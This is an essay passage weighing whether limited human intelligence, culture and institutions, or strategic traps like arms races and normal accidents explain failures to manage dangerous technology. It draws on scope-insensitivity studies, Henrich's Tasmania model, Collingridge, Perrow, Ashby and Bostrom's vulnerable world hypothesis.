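The best-known test appears in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon hired the researchers after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, expecting a damage claim based on surveys of what people would pay to protect nature. In 1991 the researchers asked 1,205 shoppers at two Georgia malls how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

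| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The figures leave out 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who named no amount or objected to the question. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant.

The economist Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, noticed that the questionnaire also described the number of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of their population. A shopper who looked at the percentages could reasonably have thought that all three numbers of birds were small. Carson was on the other side of the Exxon Valdez dispute, having helped the State of Alaska value the damage, but he conceded that the bird study supports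 insensitivity to scope if one trusts a quick survey in a mall. He countered with more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people offered significantly more for a larger benefit.

These studies refute the claim that people always ignore scale, but "significantly more" may still be only a little more. Two other researchers, Schkade and Payne, asked people the bird questions and had them think aloud as they answered. After Carson removed the two largest offers, the averages were $54 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only 64 per cent. Offers could not be expected to rise a hundredfold, because household budgets are limited, and money is an imperfect measure of concern. Still, if voters respond this way to threats from technology, they will support only slightly stronger precautions against a far worse disaster.

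The results for human lives are more mixed. Decision Research's *Psychic Numbing and Darfur* describes psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people who care about one person in need become numb to many, which he uses to explain public apathy about genocide. In experiments reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall. For example, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Similarly, a candle seems bright in a dark room but is hardly noticeable in a lit one.

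Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of these experiments. According to FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, the results were mixed. In three attempts to repeat the first experiment, people showed the opposite effect, valuing the same rescue more when more lives were at risk.

Another much-discussed claim is that compassion collapses as the number of victims grows. In 2011 the psychologists Cameron and Payne suggested that people may hold back their feelings because they expect a large group to need costly help. If so, compassion is limited partly by motive rather than by people's capacity to feel. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* describes a replication in which nearly 1,200 people felt more compassion for eight children than for one. The difference was small, with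 the number of children explaining only about 2 per cent of the variation in compassion.

*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* reports a brain-imaging study that fits Slovic's account better. Its 25 participants read headlines about dangers to between one and tens of thousands of people. Their brain responses grew with the amount of money at risk but shrank with the number of lives at risk in their own country. For lives abroad, responses were strongest for moderate numbers. With so few participants, this evidence is only suggestive.

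Overall, people respond to scale, but much too weakly, and the evidence that they feel less for many victims than for one is shaky. Their response also depends on how the question is presented. *Frozen by stress* describes a study by Hsee and Rottenstreich, who found that people would donate about as much for one panda as for four when the presentation was emotional, but more for four when dots represented the pandas. The paper itself found that stress makes people less sensitive to scale, which is worrying because governments often make their most dangerous decisions in a crisis.

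Donors respond more consistently to scale if a charity first asks what they would give to one person and then what they would give to the whole group. Carson reports a survey about restoring Mono Lake in California in which each respondent valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first but the third much less, because it would have toppled many of the rock towers for which the lake is famous. When people compare several options, they evidently pay attention to what each would change. In *Scope insensitivity*, Dickert (2015) also looks to deliberate thought to correct intuitive judgements about the value of lives. This supports Harris, since reasoning makes up for the weak feelings.

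### A cleverer species with the same motives

Like the threshold argument, the emotional view starts from the premise that evolution is slow and civilisation develops fast, but it concludes that human feelings have had no time to adapt to civilisation. This conclusion doesn't depend on the margin. Even a species with a margin of 50 units in the earlier example would have evolved before its first cities, and if its ancestors lived in small groups, its emotions would suit small groups.

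If Gwern is right that humans struggle because they have only just enough intelligence, a more intelligent species with human motives would manage the same technologies better. According to the emotional view, it would do no better, and if Persson and Savulescu are right, it might do worse, because it would get dangerous weapons sooner.

The way people fail to manage a technology offers some evidence of whether they lack understanding or concern. If they don't understand it, the harm should surprise nearly everyone, but if they don't care enough, somebody should have given a good warning that others ignored. Both have happened. Chemists introduced the refrigerants called CFCs around 1930, and nobody realised until the 1970s that they could damage the ozone layer. By contrast, in June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a group of atomic scientists led by James Franck warned the American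 government of a nuclear arms race.

However, ignored warnings are weaker evidence for the emotional view than they seem. Governments receive many warnings, most of them wrong or exaggerated, and it takes intelligence to tell which ones to believe. A more intelligent species might ignore fewer accurate warnings without caring any more about the victims.

A species might also recognise its own weakness and plan around it. A drinker who knows his habits can avoid keeping whisky in the house. He has to want to stop when he goes shopping, but he doesn't need to be strong-willed every evening. Persson and Savulescu are right that knowing what is good doesn't by itself make people do it. But a species that only occasionally cared enough to act could use those occasions to make rules that restrain it the rest of the time.

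## The view that culture, institutions and trial and error make up for limited minds

People inherit most of the rules that restrain them, along with nearly everything else they know, and some writers argue that this inheritance makes up for the limits of individual minds. If so, the brain does not fix a species' capacity to manage technology, and even a species close to the threshold could become good at it.

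### Knowledge that no individual worked out

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon eat large amounts of bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but it would leave small doses of cyanide that harm people over many years. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that no individual could easily have worked this out, because a cook who skipped a step would see no harm for years and would then have no reason to suspect her cooking. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the procedure, and cassava still poisons people there.

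Delayed harm is perhaps the best reason to think managing a technology is harder than making it. But the Tukanoans show that a population can learn to prevent a delayed harm that none of its members understands. This may take many generations, and many people may fall ill in the meantime.

Henrich built on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who showed mathematically in the 1980s how copying can improve a population's skills. If people tend to copy whoever does best, lucky mistakes spread and unlucky ones die out, so ordinary people can end up with tools that none of them could have invented. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich call the resulting network of minds a "collective brain". In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) write that, in Henrich's view, the products of this process set humans apart from other animals, rather than inborn intelligence. The economist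 Brad DeLong goes further in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, saying that humanity's collective brain is already a superintelligence.

Modern inventors depend on the collective brain too. Robin Hanson gives an example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped. He thinks most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

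### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how large such a community has to be. In his model, *N* people in each generation try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, because it is hard to learn a difficult skill by watching. Their attempts also vary, with a spread of β, so a few people make lucky mistakes and end up better than the person they copied. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill changes in each generation by

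−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich used for people's attempts. Skill grows if *N* is greater than *e* raised to the power (α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it fades.

If a skill's α is nine times β, the power is 9 − 0.577 = 8.423, and *e* to that power is about 4,550. A population with more learners than this will improve at the skill, while a smaller one will gradually lose it even though its members are just as clever. An easier skill, with α only five times β, needs just 83 learners. The table shows how much the average skill changes per generation, measured in units of β.

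| Learners | Hard skill (α/β = 9) | Easier skill (α/β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +0.8 | +4.8 |
| 4,550 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 800 | −1.7 | +2.3 |

A population that shrinks from 10,000 learners to 800 will keep improving at easy skills while it loses hard ones. If everyone makes the same mistake, nobody does better than the others, so it helps if people misunderstand what they see in different ways. More varied mistakes (a larger β) include more lucky ones.

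### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people then known, with about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

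The Tasmanians' ancestors seem to have had more. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared from sites across the island slightly earlier, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimated that an island of 4,000 people had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, the old and half of the adults, since men and women did different work. That is enough for the easier skill in the table but far too few for the harder one.

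Henrich disputed the suggestion that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in a cold, wet climate. He compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh. The Fuegians also hunted seals, but they had nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and they made their bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

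Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly all of this. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. The evidence from fish bones is also in doubt, as Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

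Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model depends on everybody copying the best person. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that a little copying of successful people is enough. If people copy the best person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes only a tenth as fast, but the critical number of learners is still 4,550. They cite evidence that people in small societies do learn this way, including Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

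Studies that compare living or recent societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two of them found that larger populations had more complex technology. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Vaesen's co-author Collard with Ruttle and colleagues, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies counted the wrong people. They argue that a small group that trades and marries with its neighbours can learn from all of them, so counting only the group misses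 many of the people it learns from. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures those contacts.

Laboratory experiments on group size have also produced conflicting results. In a computer game designed by Maxime Derex and others, players had to copy and improve an arrowhead or a fishing net, and larger groups were better at preserving the design of the net, which was more complex. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew further over successive generations when each person could study one earlier plane, but did not improve when people could study two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded people's working memory.

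Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model, and Henrich and colleagues now say that little depends on it. This matters less for the shortfall claim, because neither side attributes differences in technology to differences in brains. Vaesen and colleagues suggest population pressure, environmental risk or specialisation. A specialist blacksmith, for example, can master harder techniques than a farmer who also has to make his own tools. On either account, a group's circumstances greatly affect what its members can do.

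### A threshold of population and contact

If Henrich's model is roughly right, the threshold for a technological civilisation depends on how many people are connected as well as how intelligent they are. A species that falls short of it in scattered bands can cross it by living in towns. The people of 100,000 years ago may have been intelligent enough to start a civilisation but had too few people in contact with one another. Henrich suggests that even the difference between Neanderthal and modern human technology might come from group size rather than genes.

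Contact between populations may matter as much as their size. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which separate populations develop their own inventions, and occasional migrants combine these inventions into new ones. If a people with carts meets a people with horses, they can build a horse-drawn cart, even if their combined population hasn't grown.

Like Reay's point about climate and diet, this weakens the argument from slow evolution, because people may have had to wait for larger populations and more contact between groups rather than for better brains.

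It is less clear that the same process improves the management of technology, because it works only if people can tell who is doing well. Anybody can see who catches the most fish. But if one engineer builds a dam that should fail once in 100 years and another builds one that should fail once in 10,000, both dams will probably outlast their builders. Under Henrich's formula, if learners cannot tell the difference and never copy the more successful person, average skill does not improve, however many learners there are.

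The Tukanoans did learn to prevent a delayed harm, so doing this is difficult but not impossible. But they could learn from many households over many generations, and some households must have stayed healthier than others. People who want to protect the ozone layer cannot learn this way because there is only one atmosphere.

Institutions can partly make up for this by making failures visible. Investigators take apart a crashed aircraft and publish what they find, so every airline can learn from one airline's accident. A pilot can then follow a checklist without knowing about the crashes that led to it, much as a Tukanoan cook follows a recipe.

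### Are some problems beyond human minds?

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that any mind able to create explanations can, in principle, understand whatever any other mind can. Like the comparison with Turing-completeness, this makes the crucial ability all-or-nothing, so the size of the human margin hardly matters. On this view, humans could follow any steps that a cleverer being takes, only more slowly, using paper and computers when their memory runs out. Deutsch concludes that people will always have problems but can solve any problem unless the laws of physics forbid it.

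The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989) he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and humans can understand things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with humans. He thinks the brain produces consciousness in a natural way, but that people will never understand how.

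Deutsch would answer that rats and monkeys do not create explanations, so their limits are not evidence of human ones. This is a good reply if the ability to explain is all-or-nothing, but nobody has shown that it is. McGinn's view is also weak, because nobody can tell a problem humans can never solve from one they have not solved yet, and people have solved many that once seemed hopeless. His main example also has little to do with whether a pesticide is safe or a treaty will hold. Cognitive closure would support the shortfall claim only if humans could not understand something they needed to know to manage a technology, and there is no clear example of this.

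Even if Deutsch is right, people may not solve a problem in time. Any home computer can in principle find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but with the best published methods it would not finish before the Sun burned out. People can also be slow to use a solution they already have. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cures scurvy, but the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice throughout the fleet until the 1790s. Thousands of sailors died in the meantime, though the navy survived because scurvy never threatened to kill everyone at once.

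Deutsch accepts that societies can fail. He thinks past civilisations collapsed because they lacked knowledge that would have saved them, and that open societies have to keep learning faster than their enemies. But this makes intelligence important again. Suppose a new technology will do irreversible harm in 20 years, and a species needs 30 years to understand why. A species that thinks twice as fast needs 15. Both can create explanations, so in Deutsch's sense they are equally capable, but only the second will understand the danger in time. His argument refutes the claim that humans could never learn to control what they build, but not the shortfall claim, which requires only that they will learn too slowly.

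### Trial and error

People who cannot foresee every danger may still be able to notice mistakes and correct them. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation.

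One of Wildavsky's reasons was that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur. A town that spends everything on a wall against floods will have nothing left for a fire or an epidemic. If it spends the money on doctors, lorries and stores of food, it can respond to all three, though it will cope less well with a flood than if it had built the wall. He thought that wealth and general knowledge protect people in this way, and that a society makes itself less safe if it gives them up to avoid hypothetical risks.

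He also objected to the rule that nobody may try anything new until someone has shown that it is safe. The same drug may harm some patients and save others, so banning it prevents both the harm and the benefit. Nor can anyone discover all of a drug's effects without giving it to people. Wildavsky favoured many small, independent trials, whose errors would do little harm and teach people something. He accepted that anticipation works better when people can reliably predict a danger and know how to prevent it, but he thought this was rare.

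This is a strong argument against the shortfall claim, because trial and error greatly reduces the foresight needed to manage a technology. People don't need to understand a new technology in advance if they can try it on a small scale and stop when something goes wrong.

Trial and error fails if the first serious error leaves no chance to try again. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience of things like poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and wars, which happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do better next time, so people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before seeing a single example. Bostrom adds that institutions developed for managing other risks may not work for these. Everybody benefits when somebody reduces an existential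 risk, including those who contributed nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb, which some people feared would set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists could not safely test this by exploding a bomb, so they did the calculations and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. Anticipation worked in this case, but only because the necessary physics was already well understood.

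People can sometimes learn about a catastrophe from a milder version of it. Bostrom notes that small meteorites help astronomers estimate how often large ones strike. Around 2000, Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. People learned from this, without anyone dying, that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. But the researchers published their results, so anyone who wanted to make such a virus could learn from them too. Bostrom thinks most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

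We can learn little about rare disasters from a long run of successes. If a dangerous experiment has gone well 100 times, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 3 per cent each time, because an experiment that risky would have about a 5 per cent chance of going well 100 times in a row. That evidence may be good enough for a new kind of bridge, but not for something that could kill everyone.

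Wildavsky and Bostrom are therefore right about different technologies. Most inventions can do only limited harm at first, so people can make up for poor foresight by learning from their mistakes. The question is how many technologies could do much greater harm from the start. Bostrom wrote that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. If he is right, people developed nearly all their habits of managing technology before their mistakes posed a significant existential risk.

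### How far culture can make up for a weaker brain

Defenders of the threshold claim can accept that culture matters enormously. They argue that culture multiplies what individuals can do, so a species with barely adequate brains will get less out of it than a smarter one would, just as someone who can barely read gets little out of a library.

Henrich's own model supports part of this answer. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, but he also says that α and β depend partly on how people think. Cleverer learners would presumably lose less in copying. If they reduced α from nine times β to eight, the critical number of learners would fall from 4,550 to about 1,670. If a species copied so poorly that α was 20 times β for the same skill, the critical number would rise to about 270 million. Because skill depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, a larger population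 makes up for lower intelligence only slowly, and a species slightly below the human level might never have enough members to start accumulating skill.

The same arithmetic suggests how far culture has already raised human capacity. A connected population of 800 learners can sustain skills for which α is up to 7.3 times β. If all 8 billion people alive today could learn from one another, the maximum ratio would be 23.4, about three times as high, with no change in anybody's brain. This figure is an upper limit because nobody can choose among 8 billion teachers, but it leaves out writing and computers, which reduce α directly.

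However, if capacity is ability multiplied by culture, it can keep growing as long as culture does, even if ability stays the same. To establish a limit, those who argue for a threshold must also show that some part of the work has to happen in one person's mind. Division of labour cannot help with that part, and the paper-plane experiment suggests that extra information may even hinder it.

Noticing that separate facts add up to a danger may require one person to consider them all together. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, and added that they posed no conceivable hazard. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that ultraviolet light would break the gases apart high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine released would destroy ozone. Much of the information they needed had already been published, but someone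 still had to connect it. A larger scientific community makes it more likely that someone will, which supports the view that culture makes up for limited minds. But if a danger depends on more facts than any one person can hold in mind, adding people may not help unless they find a way to divide or simplify the problem.

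## The view that greater intelligence would not solve the problem

Some writers think that much of the trouble with technology comes from the situation that any technological species gets into, even one much more intelligent than ours. Such a species might hold all the relevant facts in mind, foresee a danger and still fail to avoid it. For example, two governments may both know that a weapon threatens everyone, and both build it for fear of the other.

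### Why clever rivals race

Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing the same dangerous technology. Each can be careful, testing everything and going slowly, or reckless, hurrying to get ahead. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is reckless | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, can each develop a technology carefully or recklessly. If B is careful, A gets 5 by being reckless and only 3 by being careful. If B is reckless, A gets 1 by being reckless and nothing by being careful. A does better by being reckless whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and more intelligent players would only see sooner that recklessness is the better choice for each of them.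 The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that two players who know they reason identically should both cooperate, since they will reach the same conclusion, but rival governments rarely have grounds to believe this of each other.

Repeated play can change the result. Suppose each country is careful until the other is reckless, and reckless for ever afterwards. Let *d* be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. Staying careful is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A country that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Staying careful is at least as good if

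3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*

which means that *d* must be 0.5 or more. At 0.9, staying careful is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At 0.4, staying careful is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Both countries have to give the future enough weight, because one impatient country is enough to start the race.

The weight *d* depends on both a country's patience and the chance of another round. If each round has a 60 per cent chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient country has a *d* of only 0.4, so it cheats. Some experiments suggest that cleverer people may be better at keeping cooperation going, but cleverness doesn't create a second round in a race that one side can win for good. It also doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Both countries will be reckless in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect, so they have no reason to be careful in the round before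 it, and so on back to the first.

The example leaves out much of what diplomats do. Suppose a treaty fines a reckless country 10 units if inspectors catch it. Cheating gains a country at most 2 units, so it is no longer worthwhile once inspectors catch more than one cheat in five. Clever engineers can invent better instruments for inspectors, but somebody still has to collect the fine, and no court can force a nuclear power to pay it.

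The example also assumes that both countries know their payoffs. If recklessness would probably kill the winner as well, the payoff of 5 might really be 2. Each country would then prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be careful too. Greater intelligence would help a species notice this and avoid a needless race, though it might not be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1 per cent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. He thinks their leaders might have gone ahead anyway, because they feared that Hitler would.

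### Learning about harm too late

Even a single country with no rivals has to decide when to intervene. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, people could easily have altered the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could predict what exhaust fumes would do to cities. Half a century later the smog was obvious, but suburbs and motorways had been built for the car and millions of jobs depended on it.

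*Social Control of Technological Risks* says that groups form around a technology that have an interest in keeping it, and that they obstruct efforts to control it. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as a version of the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than the laws that govern it.

A more intelligent species would presumably notice harm sooner, but it might also adopt technologies sooner. Suppose people notice a harm after 20 years, and the cost of change doubles every 5 years. They will pay 16 times the original cost. A species that noticed after 10 years would pay only 4 times the original cost. But if it also built its cities around the technology twice as fast, so that the cost doubled every two and a half years, it would pay 16 times the original cost too.

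Some of the delay also has causes other than limited intelligence. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer, and even the most brilliant doctor can't make the tumours appear sooner. She might predict them from animal tests or from how the fibres behave in the lungs, so intelligence shortens the delay to the extent that people can act on such predictions instead of waiting for cases.

The dilemma is best read as a tendency, because people sometimes foresee harm while change is still easy. American health experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925, only two years after it went on sale, but they lacked proof and the companies had money at stake.

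Collingridge still saw some hope of controlling technology. He advised people to choose technologies that they could correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects his work with incrementalism, or proceeding in small steps, which is close to Wildavsky's case for many small trials. This approach requires prudence more than foresight, since planners can keep a way out without knowing why anyone might need it. It also requires sacrifices that a country racing its rivals may not want to make.

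### Accidents that nobody could foresee

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

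Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, so there is little time to put things right. He called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

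Greater intelligence might be of limited use because the number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other. One with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An engineer who could check ten times as many pairs could handle only about three times as many parts, and fewer still if the dangerous combinations involved three or more parts.

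Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safety devices may create new kinds of accident, because they add more parts to the system. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They called these "high-reliability organisations" and studied them on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and in electricity grids. They attributed the good safety record to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, crews who could act on their own within a shared discipline, careful study of near misses, and plenty of back-ups.

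In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) answer that these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far apart, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. The staff also know nearly everything technical about their work. The American Space Shuttle, by contrast, had over 4,000 critical components, and NASA typically had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing flights despite a possible problem. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades when a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

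Air traffic control shows, however, that people can make a dangerous activity safer by loosening the connections between its parts. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, back-ups. Engineers can also remove hazardous materials, simplify designs or separate the parts. They don't have to foresee every accident. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

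Finding a simpler design that does the same job takes a great deal of intelligence, which is a good reply to the claim that intelligence would not help. But complex, tightly coupled designs often perform better or cost less, so someone has to accept worse performance or higher costs for the sake of safety. Deadlines can make that harder. Shortly before the Columbia accident, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline.

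### More disturbances than responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to state exactly how much variety a manager has to cope with. He imagined a game in which one player chooses a disturbance and the other, the regulator, chooses a response. Suppose the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. If there are 32 disturbances and 4 responses, at least one response has to serve for 8 or more disturbances, each leading to a different outcome. The regulator therefore can't reduce the number of outcomes below 8. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least 32 responses.

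According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of situations a regulator may face divided by the number of responses it has. Ashby pointed out that this is a mathematical theorem, so no invention will overturn it. Five dangers that may each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and a sixth gives 64. With 4 responses, those 64 combinations leave at least 16 outcomes. A species that added one independent danger every decade would have to double its responses every decade to keep that minimum from growing.

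The law applies to every species, but it gives little support to the view that greater intelligence would not help. A more intelligent species would probably have more responses, so it could control more. If anything, the law suggests how a shortage of intelligence might matter.

A few responses can also be enough if one response works for several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, but gin and sherry are enough because sherry suits both men. If a response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum in the larger example falls from 8 to 8/*k*.

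Passive protection works similarly. A tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each bite, because its shell stops most of them. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

People can also divide the work. If five dangers don't interact, five people can each watch one and either act or do nothing. Together they have 32 possible responses, though each person chooses between only two. If the dangers do interact, somebody has to consider the combinations. Institutions can therefore make up for individuals' limited intelligence much more easily when the dangers are loosely coupled.

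### Technologies that might destroy anyone who finds them

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. He asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He sets the threshold for devastation far short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's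 people or a loss of over half of global output for more than a decade.

Nick Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody could have known that before studying the physics. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered the easy method in the 1930s. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had kept quiet, someone else would have found the method, and greater intelligence would not have helped him prevent either outcome.

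Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Powerful states gain by using a weapon first | A nuclear strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| Very many people each do slight harm, and it adds up | Warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |
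| Everyone overlooks a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter |

He considers the last example extremely unlikely, but experts do make such mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Greater intelligence would help most with errors like this one and least with problems caused by what people want.

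Better motives might not help much either. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from them by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the technology, a catastrophe might take one attacker or several thousand, and halving the number of willing attackers prevents it only if there were enough of them before and too few remain. This is a problem for Persson and Savulescu, who hope to make people more moral.

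He concludes that only two remedies would work generally: policing good enough to stop nearly every attack in advance, and a global authority able to settle the most dangerous conflicts. He imagines an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software looks for suspicious behaviour. He admits that such powers could keep a despot in office permanently, and he does not say that the benefits outweigh this risk. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

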